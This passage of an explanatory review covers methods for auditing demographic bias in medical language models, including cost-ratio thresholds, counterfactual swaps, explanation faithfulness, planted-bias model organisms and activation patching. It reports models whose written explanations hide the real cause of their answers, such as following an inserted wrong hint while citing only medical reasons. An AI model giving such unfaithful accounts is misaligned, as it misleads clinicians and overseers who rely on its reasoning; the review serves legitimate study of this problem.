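GPT-4o mini also judged whether the explanations relied on stereotypes and flagged 3,128 of them, well over half. It put 1,932 of these in the category "Other", and again no clinician checked them. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues describe the whole method as a way to find cases for experts to review, which fairly describes what automated judges can support.

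The two tests are more useful together because a model that ignored the patient would pass the demographic test and fail the counterfactual one. But the researchers never added a demographic phrase to a case with changed evidence, so their results can't show whether the phrase matters less when the evidence is strong.

### Is the difference in the belief or in the decision?

A model may give two patients the same probability of disease and still recommend different care. A recommendation depends on how likely the disease is and on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let p be the probability of disease, and let R be the *cost ratio*, which is how many times worse it is to miss the disease than to refer a healthy patient to hospital. If an unnecessary referral has a cost of 1, the expected costs are:

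- cost of not referring = p × R
- cost of referring = (1 − p) × 1

Referring is better when p × R is greater than 1 − p. Rearranging this gives the decision threshold:

threshold = 1 ÷ (1 + R)

The two patients with moderate evidence had probabilities of 50.5% and 33.6%. Whether they should get different recommendations depends on the cost ratio:

| Cost ratio | Threshold | Who should get a referral? |
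|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 9.1% | Both |
| 5:1 | 16.7% | Both |
| 1:1 | 50% | Only the first |
| 1:5 | 83.3% | Neither |

The two patients should get different recommendations only if missing the disease is between about one and two times as bad as an unnecessary trip to hospital. For a dangerous disease, it is usually far more than twice as bad. If it is five times as bad, both patients should be referred, and a model that refers only the first has made an error, even though a sound base rate justifies the 17-point gap in probability.

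Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, developed a way to measure a model's probabilities and its decision threshold separately. They used 1,248 versions of the cases from the earlier test of ChatGPT Health. In one conversation, the model gave the probability that the patient needed emergency care. In another, it answered yes or no when asked whether the patient should go to the emergency department. Keeping the conversations separate prevented the first answer from influencing the second.

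The researchers then found the threshold that best reproduced the model's decisions from its probabilities. If a model refers nearly everyone above 20% and almost nobody below, its threshold is 20%, which implies that it treats failing to refer a patient who needs it as four times as bad as referring one who doesn't. A single threshold accounted for roughly 80–100% of the decisions, depending on the model and the instructions. The method needs no access to the model's internal activity.

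These results help explain the earlier finding that ChatGPT Health missed about half of the clear emergencies. Given one emergency and one non-emergency, every model the team tested assigned the higher probability to the emergency at least 95% of the time. The models included GPT-5-mini, which reportedly underlies ChatGPT Health, so a lack of medical knowledge was probably not the main problem. When the prompt described a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, GPT-5-mini caught roughly 50% more emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals.

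A lower threshold alone would normally cause more false alarms. The original decisions therefore probably also departed from the model's own probabilities. Yamin and colleagues say the threshold doesn't explain the whole failure. They couldn't test the deployed product, whose instructions are not public.

GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering closely followed the cost ratio stated in the prompt over most of the range. Claude models adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, and GPT-5-mini hardly adjusted without reasoning. When the prompt stated no ratio, the implied ratio differed a lot between models and between reasoning settings of the same model.

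The cases varied the patient's race and sex, but the paper does not compare the implied cost ratios of different groups. That comparison would be a natural next step, and the team has published the probabilities and decisions. As an invented example, suppose a model's threshold was 17% for men and 33% for women. The implied cost ratios would be about 5:1 and 2:1. The model would then be acting as if missing an emergency were less than half as serious in a woman as in a man, which an audit of its probabilities alone would not detect.

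The remedy depends on whether the probabilities or the threshold differ between groups. If the probabilities are wrong for one group, the model needs better medical knowledge or better use of the findings. If the threshold differs, stating a cost ratio in the prompt or applying a fixed threshold to the model's probabilities might be enough. Some differences in the threshold are reasonable, for instance if a patient lives far from a hospital and could not return quickly, but a difference based on race is much harder to justify.

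The published data may be too limited to answer the question, because the 1,248 versions come from only 78 cases and the comparison by race would be between Black patients and patients whose race the text does not state.

The method also assumes that the probability a model states is close to the one it acts on. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested this by presenting the same decision as a probability threshold, as a pair of costs and as a bet. It concludes that stated probabilities are a useful guide to the direction of a model's beliefs, but its actions need not follow from them exactly. Asking a model how it weighs the two errors is no substitute for inferring this from its decisions. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on diagnoses such as diabetes and heart disease, and none accurately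 described the cost ratio that explained its decisions.

The wording of the request for a probability also matters. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) includes a prompt stating that the model's score will be the distance between its estimate and the true outcome, counted as 0 or 1. That rule rewards exaggeration. If the real probability is 30%, an honest answer of 0.30 has an expected error of 0.42, while an answer of 0 has an expected error of 0.30. A model that minimized its expected error would therefore report 0 or 1 instead of the probabilities that the researchers wanted to compare.

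### Do the model's own numbers agree?

If a model states its base rate and how strong it considers the evidence, Bayes' rule gives the conclusion it should reach. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) ran this check on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using questions about occupations rather than diseases. In the questions, a man and a woman work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated the probability that the man was the doctor, then estimated it again after learning that one of the two had performed surgery. They also estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery.

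Before being told who had operated, Claude typically estimated a 67% probability that the man was the doctor, and GPT-4o 73%. In at least 99% of the sessions, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at zero, which implies a 100% probability that whoever operated was the doctor, regardless of sex. Their final estimates were close to this, so strong evidence overrode the base rate, as it should in the conclusive cases of a crossed design.

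The agreement wasn't perfect, and it depended on the order of the questions. When Claude first had to estimate how many nurses perform surgery, its final answer was 100% in all 210 sessions. When that question came last, its typical answer was 95%. Asking for the inputs first can therefore improve the reasoning a researcher is trying to audit. To avoid this, researchers can ask each question in a separate conversation, as the triage study did.

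In a second experiment, the models made similar estimates about a pilot and a flight attendant. They then rated a person who claimed that a man who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had. On scales from 1 to 7 for fairness, justice, accuracy and intelligence, Claude typically gave this person a 1 and GPT-4o a 2. People in an earlier study typically gave ratings of 3 to 4. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy because the models rated someone poorly for using a base rate just after using one themselves.

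The charge doesn't quite hold for the models, because they estimated in the first experiment that nurses never perform surgery. By that estimate, a man and a woman who have both operated are equally certain to be doctors, so the person's claim is false and a low accuracy rating is consistent with the estimate. The charge fits the human participants better, because they thought that some nurses do perform surgery, in which case the base rate could still matter. The models' very low ratings may still reflect a learned tendency to reject any statement that links a job to a sex. In medicine, a similar tendency could lead a model to reject a correct statement about who gets lupus.

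In a medical version, the model would give the base rate in each group, how common the finding is with and without the disease, and the final probability for each patient. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) has human raters assess similar reasoning without requiring numbers. Raters give top marks to a model that changes its diagnosis in proportion to new evidence, accounts for base rates and avoids counting related findings twice. They apply this part of the rubric only when a case reveals information in stages or otherwise makes a change of opinion visible, since a single answer to a complete case can't show one.

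The numerical version can also help locate an error. Suppose a model outputs base rates of 2% and 1% for two patients and a likelihood ratio of 50 for both, but gives final probabilities of 50% and 15%. A 1% base rate and a likelihood ratio of 50 give about 34%, so the model combined the second patient's numbers incorrectly.

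## Do the model's written explanations reveal what drove the answer?

Chatbots usually explain their medical answers, so a doctor can look for demographic reasoning by reading the explanations. If a model writes that lupus is likely because the patient is a young Black woman, the doctor can spot the problem without rerunning the case or knowing statistics. Reading also works for a single patient, whereas a demographic swap may need hundreds of cases to detect a modest effect.

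A model generates its explanation the same way it generates any other text, and developers reward explanations that people rate highly. Neither process requires the explanation to name the factors that changed the answer. A *faithful explanation* is one that does name them. An unfaithful explanation can still be medically sound. For example, a model might diagnose lupus from the patient's age and race, then list the rash and the antibodies as its reasons.

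### Omissions and false leads

An explanation can mislead by leaving out an attribute that changed the answer, or by citing one that made no difference:

| | Explanation cites the attribute | Explanation doesn't cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute changed the answer | Faithful | Hidden influence |
| Attribute made no difference | False lead | Faithful |

A faithful explanation can still describe bad reasoning. If a model lowers a patient's dose because of the patient's ethnicity and gives that reason, the explanation is faithful but the dose may be wrong.

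*Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) shows how false leads can arise. It tested 47 models and found that instructions about equity made them bring up demographic attributes that the case had never stated. Only a small share of these additions came with a switch to a wrong answer. In one thyroid case, a model chose the right diagnosis, silent thyroiditis, after a neutral instruction. After the equity instruction, it discussed demographic groups and chose Hashimoto's thyroiditis instead. Most of the time the answer survived, so someone who only read the explanations would overestimate how often demographics decided it. (An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the demographic remark had no effect, because the model's probabilities may have moved without changing its choice.)

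### Comparing influence with mention

To find omissions, researchers have to measure separately what changed the answer and what the explanation cites. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, developed a method for this:

1. A helper model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question, such as the ages or genders of the people it describes.
2. The helper rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed and everything else the same.
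3. The tested model answers the original and each rewritten version 50 times, with an explanation each time.
4. The researchers calculate how far each change shifted the answers.
5. The helper reads the explanations and marks the concepts that they present as reasons.
6. The researchers check whether the concepts with the largest effects are also the ones that the explanations cite most.

The *causal concept effect* (CE) measures the shift in the answers. For a question x and a concept C:

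CE(x, C) = average over the changed values c′ of D[P(Y | x with C = c′) ‖ P(Y | x)]

Here Y is the model's answer, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is 0 when they are identical and has no upper limit:

D[P ‖ Q] = sum over the answers y of P(y) × ln[P(y) ÷ Q(y)]

The *explanation-implied effect* (EE) is the average probability that an explanation cites the concept as a reason, over the original question and its changed versions:

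EE(x, C) = average over all values c of P(explanation cites C | x with C = c)

Faithfulness is the correlation between CE and EE across the concepts in a question. It is near 1 if the explanations cite influential concepts often and unimportant ones rarely, and negative if they do the opposite.

In one example, Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man who was highly intelligent and compassionate. Candidate B was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. The model chose B in 74% of 100 runs. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose B, now a man, 30% of the time and A, now a woman, 70% of the time. If gender had made no difference, it would still have chosen B about 74% of the time.

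The causal concept effect of gender is therefore:

0.70 × ln(0.70 ÷ 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.74) ≈ 0.42

The explanation-implied effect of gender is 0, because no explanation for either version mentioned gender. The explanations mentioned traits or skills in 85% of runs before the swap and 83% after it, and age in 62% before and 72% after. In one run, the model chose candidate B and cited her problem-solving skills. In another, after the swap, it chose candidate A because a 54-year-old probably has more experience. Each reason is sensible by itself, so gender's effect on the choice is visible only when the answers from before and after the swap are compared.

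### Hidden influence on social questions

Matton and colleagues applied the method to 30 questions from a test of social bias. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, but each includes weak evidence about what the people are doing, which a model could use to justify a stereotyped choice. The faithfulness scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The margins of error are too wide to rank the models.

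Details of the setting, such as time and place, had little effect on any model's answers, and the explanations rarely cited them. The two GPT models' explanations consistently cited people's behaviour and left out their social identity, regardless of how much either affected the answer. Claude's explanations showed no clear pattern for behaviour or identity.

One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The model has to say who is generally incompetent, and "Undetermined" is one of the options.

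| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect / cited | GPT-4o: effect / cited | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect / cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 / 100% | 0.03 / 100% | 0.03 / 55% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 / 2% | 0.03 / 0% | 0.03 / 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 / 2% | 0.64 / 0% | 0.03 / 10% |
| Faithfulness | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

GPT-3.5's explanations for this question almost never cited the men's wealth, which substantially affected its answers. They still received a high faithfulness score because they always cited the most influential concept. An audit for demographic influence should therefore examine the demographic concepts directly rather than rely on an overall score.

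When the question stated the men's wealth, GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and explained that their actions were ambiguous. When the wealth was removed, it often named the man who had asked for help, although his actions were just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues attribute the large effect of wealth to safety training that makes models avoid potentially harmful answers about social groups, which differs from ordinary prejudice. A medical model could likewise become more cautious when a case states the patient's race, as Young and Matthews suspected in their pain audit, yet give only clinical reasons for its answer.

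GPT-3.5 showed an unexpected bias. It named the man asking for help more than twice as often when he was rich as when the other man was. Its explanations didn't mention income. Telling the models to avoid stereotypes did not make their explanations more faithful, and sometimes made them less so.

### Medical questions

The same team tested 30 patient cases from the US medical licensing exam. They removed facts from these cases rather than changing them, because it can be hard to judge how a changed medical value should affect the answer. Faithfulness was lower than on the social questions, at 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 90% intervals for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost reached zero.

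Test results tended to have relatively large effects on the answers, but the explanations cited some results often and others rarely. Symptoms usually had small effects on GPT-3.5 and Claude, and more varied effects on GPT-4o. In one case, a 19-year-old cheerleader with signs of anorexia had collapsed at practice. Removing her mental state on arrival changed Claude's answers more than removing any other fact (an effect of 0.32), but none of its explanations mentioned this. Nearly all of them cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10.

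Demographic attributes had little effect on the GPT models' answers, and the explanations rarely mentioned them. But 30 exam cases are a weak test. Exam cases usually contain strong medical evidence, and McCalla and colleagues found demographic effects mostly in ambiguous cases. Removing an attribute may also change the answer less than swapping it would. If a lupus case no longer states that the patient is a woman, a model may still assume that she is and give the same answer, though it might answer differently for a man. Other facts, such as a pregnancy, can also reveal the attribute, and Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts overlap like this.

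### Newer models and known causes

The models in *Walk the Talk?* date from 2024 or earlier. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 licensing exam questions. They added a line stating that a particular option was correct when it was in fact wrong:

| Model | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Explanation acknowledged the hint |
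|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | almost never |

The fall in accuracy leaves little doubt that the hint caused most of the wrong answers, yet two of the models wrote medical justifications without mentioning it. Claude was no less likely to follow the hint when it acknowledged it. The researchers detected acknowledgements by searching for phrases such as "based on the hint", which may miss subtle ones. They also examined only the short explanations in the replies, not the further reasoning that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro generate and users normally don't see. A hint is a more direct influence than a patient's race, but the experiment shows that these newer models can still leave the main cause of an answer out of their explanations.

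Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, came closer to the medical question by planting demographic biases themselves. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, to choose aggressive treatment for young patients or to choose low doses for Asian patients. The training examples contained only answers, so they did not teach the models to hide or reveal the bias. The researchers then told the models to think step by step, and another language model checked how often the reasoning used the planted attribute when the answer matched the bias:

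| Planted bias | Trained models | Explanations that used the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Asian patient → low dose | 61 | 79% |
| Woman → rheumatoid arthritis | 59 | 44% |
| Young patient → aggressive treatment | 43 | 9% |

The results for race and age may differ because nearly every case states an age, while a stated ethnicity stands out. The figures probably understate how faithful the explanations were, since the biased answer was sometimes also the medically correct one. For example, a model may have recommended aggressive treatment for a young patient because the disease required it, in which case an explanation that left out age would be faithful.

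An explanation can cite the right attribute but give a false reason for using it. One model chose the lowest dose for a 35-year-old Asian man and wrote that "genetic differences may affect the metabolism". The examples from which the model had learned to choose low doses contained no pharmacology, but a doctor might accept the explanation because some drugs do work differently in people with different ancestry.

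The researchers also used a language model to question the trained models and try to identify each bias. It succeeded most often with race and least often with age, and it did better with models whose explanations cited the attribute more often (rank correlation 0.79). It could ask up to 15 questions but asked only 3.4 on average, so it may have stopped too early on the biases that the explanations didn't reveal.

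### Do explanations change when the patient does?

Other researchers compare the explanations a model writes for different versions of the same patient. Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024), in *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*, made an early dataset for this, Counterfactual Patient Variations. They started with 1,734 difficult cases from a medical journal and removed those about pregnancy or women's health and those that already stated an ethnicity. They then wrote male, female and gender-neutral versions of the remaining cases and added five ethnic labels.

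The differences in accuracy were small. When only gender varied, every model's accuracy for men and for women was within 2 percentage points of its accuracy for gender-neutral patients. When ethnicity varied too, the largest gap was 3.8 points, for GPT-3.5. Benkirane and colleagues still concluded that correct answers can rest on biased reasoning, because the explanations differed in how strongly they leaned towards male or female language, and the pattern varied by medical specialty.

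They measured this by converting each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculating how far it lay along a "gender direction" derived from 100 pairs of sentences that differed only in gender. But the score responds to any gendered word. It is −0.08 for "father is a nurse" and 0.26 for "mother is a nurse", although neither sentence contains any reasoning. An explanation about a female patient will naturally contain "she" and "her", so a difference in scores is weak evidence that gender influenced the diagnosis. The idea behind the conclusion is sound, as the nursing example shows, but this measure can't establish it.

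MEDEQUALQA, the pronoun test of GPT-4.1, directly compares the model's explanations. Their average similarity was high, but about 5% of the pairs scored below 0.73, a range Ghosh and colleagues call the region of reasoning instability. Every set of scores has a lowest 5%, though, so this group's existence isn't a finding in itself.

What the researchers found in the group is more useful. They took 200 pairs with scores near this cut-off from each comparison and sorted them by hand into four kinds of difference:

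- The explanations emphasised different findings as decisive.
- They put the same steps in a different order.
- One included a test or treatment step that the other left out.
- They differed only in tone.

A missing treatment step could harm a patient, while a change in tone may not matter, but the average similarity score doesn't distinguish between them. It can also miss a serious difference, since two long explanations that differ only in the recommended dose would probably score close to 1. Without an instability floor, it is unclear whether the pronouns caused any of these differences. The same doubt applies to Deb Purkayastha and colleagues' measure of how far explanations drifted after a demographic phrase.

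### Deleting the evidence that an explanation cites

A deletion test removes a finding that a model gave as a reason for its answer. If the explanation is accurate, the answer might be expected to change. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, revised in October 2026, rates faithfulness as the least well-covered part of clinical reasoning and identifies only one clinical deletion study, by Afolabi and colleagues. Matton and colleagues arguably conducted another when they removed facts from exam cases.

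Afolabi and colleagues had each model answer the 100 exam questions in up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the case. They then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only 10–12% of the deletions changed the answer. They conclude that the explanations were often unfaithful, partly because deletions "more often helped rather than harmed accuracy".

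That last claim comes from comparing two rates with very different bases. GPT-5, for instance, initially got 92 questions right and 8 wrong. Deletions turned right answers wrong 5% of the time and wrong answers right 31% of the time, but there were far fewer wrong answers to correct. Multiplying each rate by the number of questions it applies to gives the effect on overall accuracy:

| Model | Right before deletion | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
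|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92 | 5% of 92 ≈ 4.6 | 31% of 8 ≈ 2.5 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86 | 11% of 86 ≈ 9.5 | 14% of 14 ≈ 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89 | 9% of 89 ≈ 8.0 | 22% of 11 ≈ 2.4 |

Deletions therefore lowered accuracy overall in all three models, as expected if the cited evidence was useful. Average accuracy after a deletion was 90% for GPT-5, 78% for Claude and 84% for Gemini.

The low share of changed answers is also weak evidence of unfaithfulness. A good doctor who diagnoses lupus from a rash, kidney problems and a specific antibody would usually keep the diagnosis if the rash were missing from the notes. *A rubric landscape* makes the similar point that deleting a step can't show whether it was unnecessary or made redundant by other information. In an example from the study, an infant has silver hair and "recurrent bacterial infections". After the researchers blanked out that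 phrase, the next sentence still mentioned his several hospital stays for bacterial infections.

The test deletes evidence from the question and lets the model write new reasoning, so it shows whether the answer depends on that evidence, but not whether the written reasoning helped produce the answer. To test that, researchers would have to edit the reasoning and have the model continue from the edited version.

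### Using an explanation as a lead

If an explanation cites a patient's race, sex or income, the next step is to swap that attribute in the same case and run both versions many times. Docking and colleagues found remarks that call for this test in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which described a disease as more common in some group. If the answers change, the researcher still has to decide whether a base rate justifies the change. Even if the answers stay the same, the remark may do harm, because a doctor who reads it could act on it.

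Researchers also need to test attributes that the explanations never cite. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates this for decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. It changes one concept at a time, uses McNemar's test with a Bonferroni correction to find those that affect the decision, and excludes any that the model's reasoning mentions, leaving the influences that a reader would miss. In the hiring test, the models did mention some effects of gender and race. A medical audit should include such effects too, because stating a bias does not make it less harmful.

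The more often a model cites an attribute when it affects the answer, the more reassuring it is when an explanation leaves that attribute out. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that an attribute drove an answer, and that the model never cites an attribute that didn't. With the rates from Wang and colleagues' planted biases, an explanation that doesn't cite race would lower that chance to about 17% (0.21 ÷ 1.21), while one that doesn't cite age would lower it only to about 48% (0.91 ÷ 1.91). For a bias that nobody planted, the auditor doesn't know these rates and can learn them only by changing the attribute and checking whether the answers change.

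## Can a model's internal activity show whether demographics were used?

Because a written explanation can leave out the attribute that changed an answer, some researchers examine the numbers the model computes while producing it. They can often identify the patient's race or sex from these numbers, but that doesn't show that the model used this information. To find out, they have to change the numbers and check whether the answer changes too.

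### Layers and activations

A language model first turns each token of text into a list of numbers. A series of layers then updates these lists, and the last token's list after the final layer determines the probabilities for the next token. The numbers that the model computes along the way are its activations. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a list of 4,096 numbers for each token, so a 500-token patient note produces more than 65 million activations.

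One part of each layer moves information between tokens. Another part, made up of thousands of units called neurons, processes each token separately and adds information associated with it. The patient's sex is more likely to appear as a pattern across many numbers, which researchers call a direction, because a single number rarely stands for one idea.

### An attribute can be readable but unused

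Researchers test whether a model's activations contain a patient's sex by recording the activations for many patients and training a simple program, called a probe, to predict sex from them. A probe will usually succeed if the text states the patient's sex, because the model has to represent the words it processes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this research, points out that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never use.

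In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a large gap between what a probe could read and what a model did. They gave 400 patient cases to Qwen 2.5 7B, and 144 of them contained a hazard such as an emergency or a dangerous drug combination. The model flagged only 65 of the hazardous cases (45%). Yet given a random hazardous case and a random harmless one, a probe scored the hazardous case higher 98.2% of the time.

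The probe's success may be partly due to the choice of cases. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that detected only whether a doctor had written the case would have scored about 83%. The probe also learned from the doctors' verdicts, so some of the ability to recognise hazards may lie in the probe rather than the model.

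A model can also represent demographic information without using it. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, had Mistral-7B predict how different groups of Americans answer opinion surveys. In some parts of the model, groups with similar opinions had similar activations (rank correlations up to 0.63). But replacing the entire demographic identity in the prompt changed the model's predictions by less than 2% of their error.

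A failed probe doesn't prove that a model ignores an attribute, either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Changing certain activations changed the model's count, even though a probe could hardly read the count from those activations.

### Activation patching, step by step

*Activation patching* copies activations from one case into another. In an invented example, two patients have the same chest pain and test results, but one is a man and the other a woman.

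1. The model processes the man's case and gives a 60% probability of a heart attack. The researchers save its activations.
2. The model processes the woman's case and gives a probability of 40%.
3. The model processes the woman's case again. At one layer and one token, the researchers replace its activations with those saved from the man's case, and the later layers continue from the new numbers.
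4. If the probability rises to 55%, the patch has produced 15 of the 20 points that separate the two patients, so the activations at that place carry much of the difference. If the probability rises only to 41%, they carry little of it.
5. The researchers repeat this for other layers and tokens.

The first two steps are an ordinary demographic swap, which already shows that the label affects the answer. Patching adds information about where in the model the effect travels, but only if the patches are narrow, because patching every token before the first layer would just recreate the man's case. *It's How You Ask* (2026) patched 1,034 pairs of prompts that differed in gender-associated wording and found the largest effects in the early layers. Large effects are to be expected there, because early patches come closest to replacing the text itself.

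Patching can also give a patient a sex or race that the text never mentions, which a swap can't do. Neither method can show whether the 20-point difference is medically justified.

### Sex and race inside OLMo-7B

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) say in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* that they were the first to use these methods on medical tasks. They began by having OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open model, generate fictional patients. As with GPT-4, most of the patients were women. Women made up 98% of those with sarcoidosis and 94% of those with multiple sclerosis, compared with real figures of about 64% and 76%.

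The researchers took the neurons' output for the word "Male" in the sentence "The patient is Male" and copied it onto the name of the disease in the request for a case. They scored each patch by how much of the possible increase in the probability of "Male" it achieved:

rewrite score = (probability after − probability before) ÷ (1 − probability before)

A patch that raised the probability from 10% to 55% would score 0.5. The highest scores came from layer 18, near the middle of the model, at the last piece of the disease's name. Copying the numbers unchanged had little effect on the patients' sex, but doubling them made every patient a man. The rest of the case changed little, and the text was about as fluent as before.

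The model also associates sex with diseases that only one sex can get. Activations from the word "prostate" in a request about prostate cancer made the invented patients male just as reliably. Outside medicine, they also changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about people such as nurses and secretaries.

Race was harder to change. Patches at layer 4 and at layers 18 to 20 had some effect, but less than the patches for sex, even when the researchers amplified them. Patching several neighbouring layers together worked better, which suggests that information about race is more spread out.

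The team then tested two medical tasks. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, removed the words that revealed the patient's sex, and asked whether the patient was at risk of depression. Patching in "female" instead of "male" raised the share of "yes" answers by 3.5 percentage points, and patching in "Black" instead of "White" raised it by 8.25. Stating the label in the text produced gaps of 3.6 points for sex and 4.3 for race. For race, the patch had about twice the effect of the label, perhaps because the researchers had doubled the activations. A patch that strong shows how far the model's answers can be shifted, which may be further than demographics shift them in an ordinary note.

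Depression is more common in women, so a base rate could justify some of the gap between the sexes. The study didn't test how much.

In the second task, the model listed possible diagnoses 500 times for each version of a case. The average position of the correct diagnosis differed by 0.24 places between men and women and by 0.08 places between Black and White patients. Both differences were statistically significant, but each comes from a single case, so they are weak evidence about other patients.

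### Breaking activations into features

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that makes activations easier to interpret. It converts the activations at one layer into a longer list of numbers called features, most of which are zero for any given token, and then approximately reconstructs the original activations from them. Because only a few features are active at a time, each tends to respond to a recognisable topic. The conversion loses information. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) reports that a public autoencoder for Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, turns 2,560 numbers into 16,384 features and has a reconstruction error of about 14%.

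In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used sparse autoencoders on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They first had to correct the labels of the autoencoders' features. Another language model usually writes these labels after reading examples from general text. One feature was labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital notes it responded to replacement heart valves.

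They then looked for the features that best predicted whether a hospital note was about a Black or a White patient. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. In both models, the best predictor was a feature that responded to terms such as "African-American". It also responded to conditions more common in Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, and to cocaine use, gunshot wounds, imprisonment and a fight with the police. A feature in gpt-oss-20b, a larger open model from OpenAI, had similar links.

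To test whether the feature affected answers, Ahsan and Wallace artificially increased it (a method called *steering*) while the models judged whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Increasing a feature for White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. None of the models' explanations gave race as a reason.

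These increases probably overstate the effect of race. The feature also responds to gunshot wounds and fights, so increasing it may suggest violence to the model whatever the patient's race. The researchers also chose how much to increase it using a score that rewarded both "yes" answers and readable text. The comparison is uneven because the features for White patients came from later layers. In the middle layer, the researchers had found only features that responded to the word "white" in any context, including "white blood cell".

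### Removing the race features

Ahsan and Wallace also set the feature to zero, to see whether this would reduce bias. It helped when the models invented patients, and it helped more than an instruction to avoid stereotypes:

| Condition | Black patients at first | With the instruction | With the feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
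| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

The more realistic tasks used hospital notes and the Q-Pain cases. The models had to judge whether a patient was at risk of one of these conditions, or whether to offer pain medication. Each case had a Black and a White version, and race significantly affected the probability of "yes" in all five combinations of model and task. The effect was largest for fibroids. If the model gave a 50% probability of "yes" for a White patient, it would give about 62% for the same notes with the patient labeled as Black.

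This time, Ahsan and Wallace removed every feature related to race or ethnicity, seven in one model and nine in the other. The effect of race didn't change in three of the five combinations. For fibroids, the 62% in the example would fall only to about 61%. Removing the features from five layers instead of one didn't work any better.

The swap had already shown that race affected the answers, so the removal must have missed most of the internal activity through which race did this. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex tasks, information about race is more dispersed and more mixed with medical concepts. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) found a similar result outside medicine, where removing any single feature made a stereotyped sentence at most 2.38% less likely.

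### Changing the neurons linked to race

In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) examined individual neurons in three open models: Qwen2.5-7B from China, Mistral-7B from France and Llama-3.1-8B from the US. They used sentences from real hospital notes that either stated the patient's race or hinted at it, for example by mentioning their language or country of origin.

The researchers searched the last four layers for neurons linked to each group and checked which words each neuron made more likely. Some promoted group names, while others promoted countries or surnames. One neuron they linked to Black patients in Qwen promoted "racist", "Harlem" and "segregation". The neurons they found when race was stated were partly different from those they found when it was hinted at. For White patients, many of the hints involved Russia, because Russian was the most common language mentioned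 in their notes.

The models then had to guess each patient's race from the hints. Llama answered "Asian" for 395 of 537 White patients. Qwen made the same mistake for 27 White patients, while Mistral wrongly classified 16 as Black.

Hu and colleagues reversed the effect of the neurons linked to the wrong answer, so neurons that had promoted "Asian" now suppressed it. Reversing the neurons found from stated race eliminated the original mistake in all three models. Qwen then answered correctly for all of the misclassified patients, Llama for about 80% and Mistral for 75%. Stronger changes worsened the results, and at the highest setting 63% of Qwen's answers were unusable. Reversing the neurons found from hints left part of the original bias. In Llama, the neurons found from hints had been more active than those found from stated race, so a neuron's activity did not reliably indicate its influence.

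The corrections may not mean that the model inferred anything different about the patients. The neurons were in the last few layers and promoted words such as "Asian", so reversing them may only have blocked the word. With "Asian" blocked, only two options remained, and "White" was correct for these patients. A fuller test would include Asian patients, since the same change could make the model wrong about them. Because the task was to guess race, it is also unclear whether these neurons affect diagnosis or treatment.

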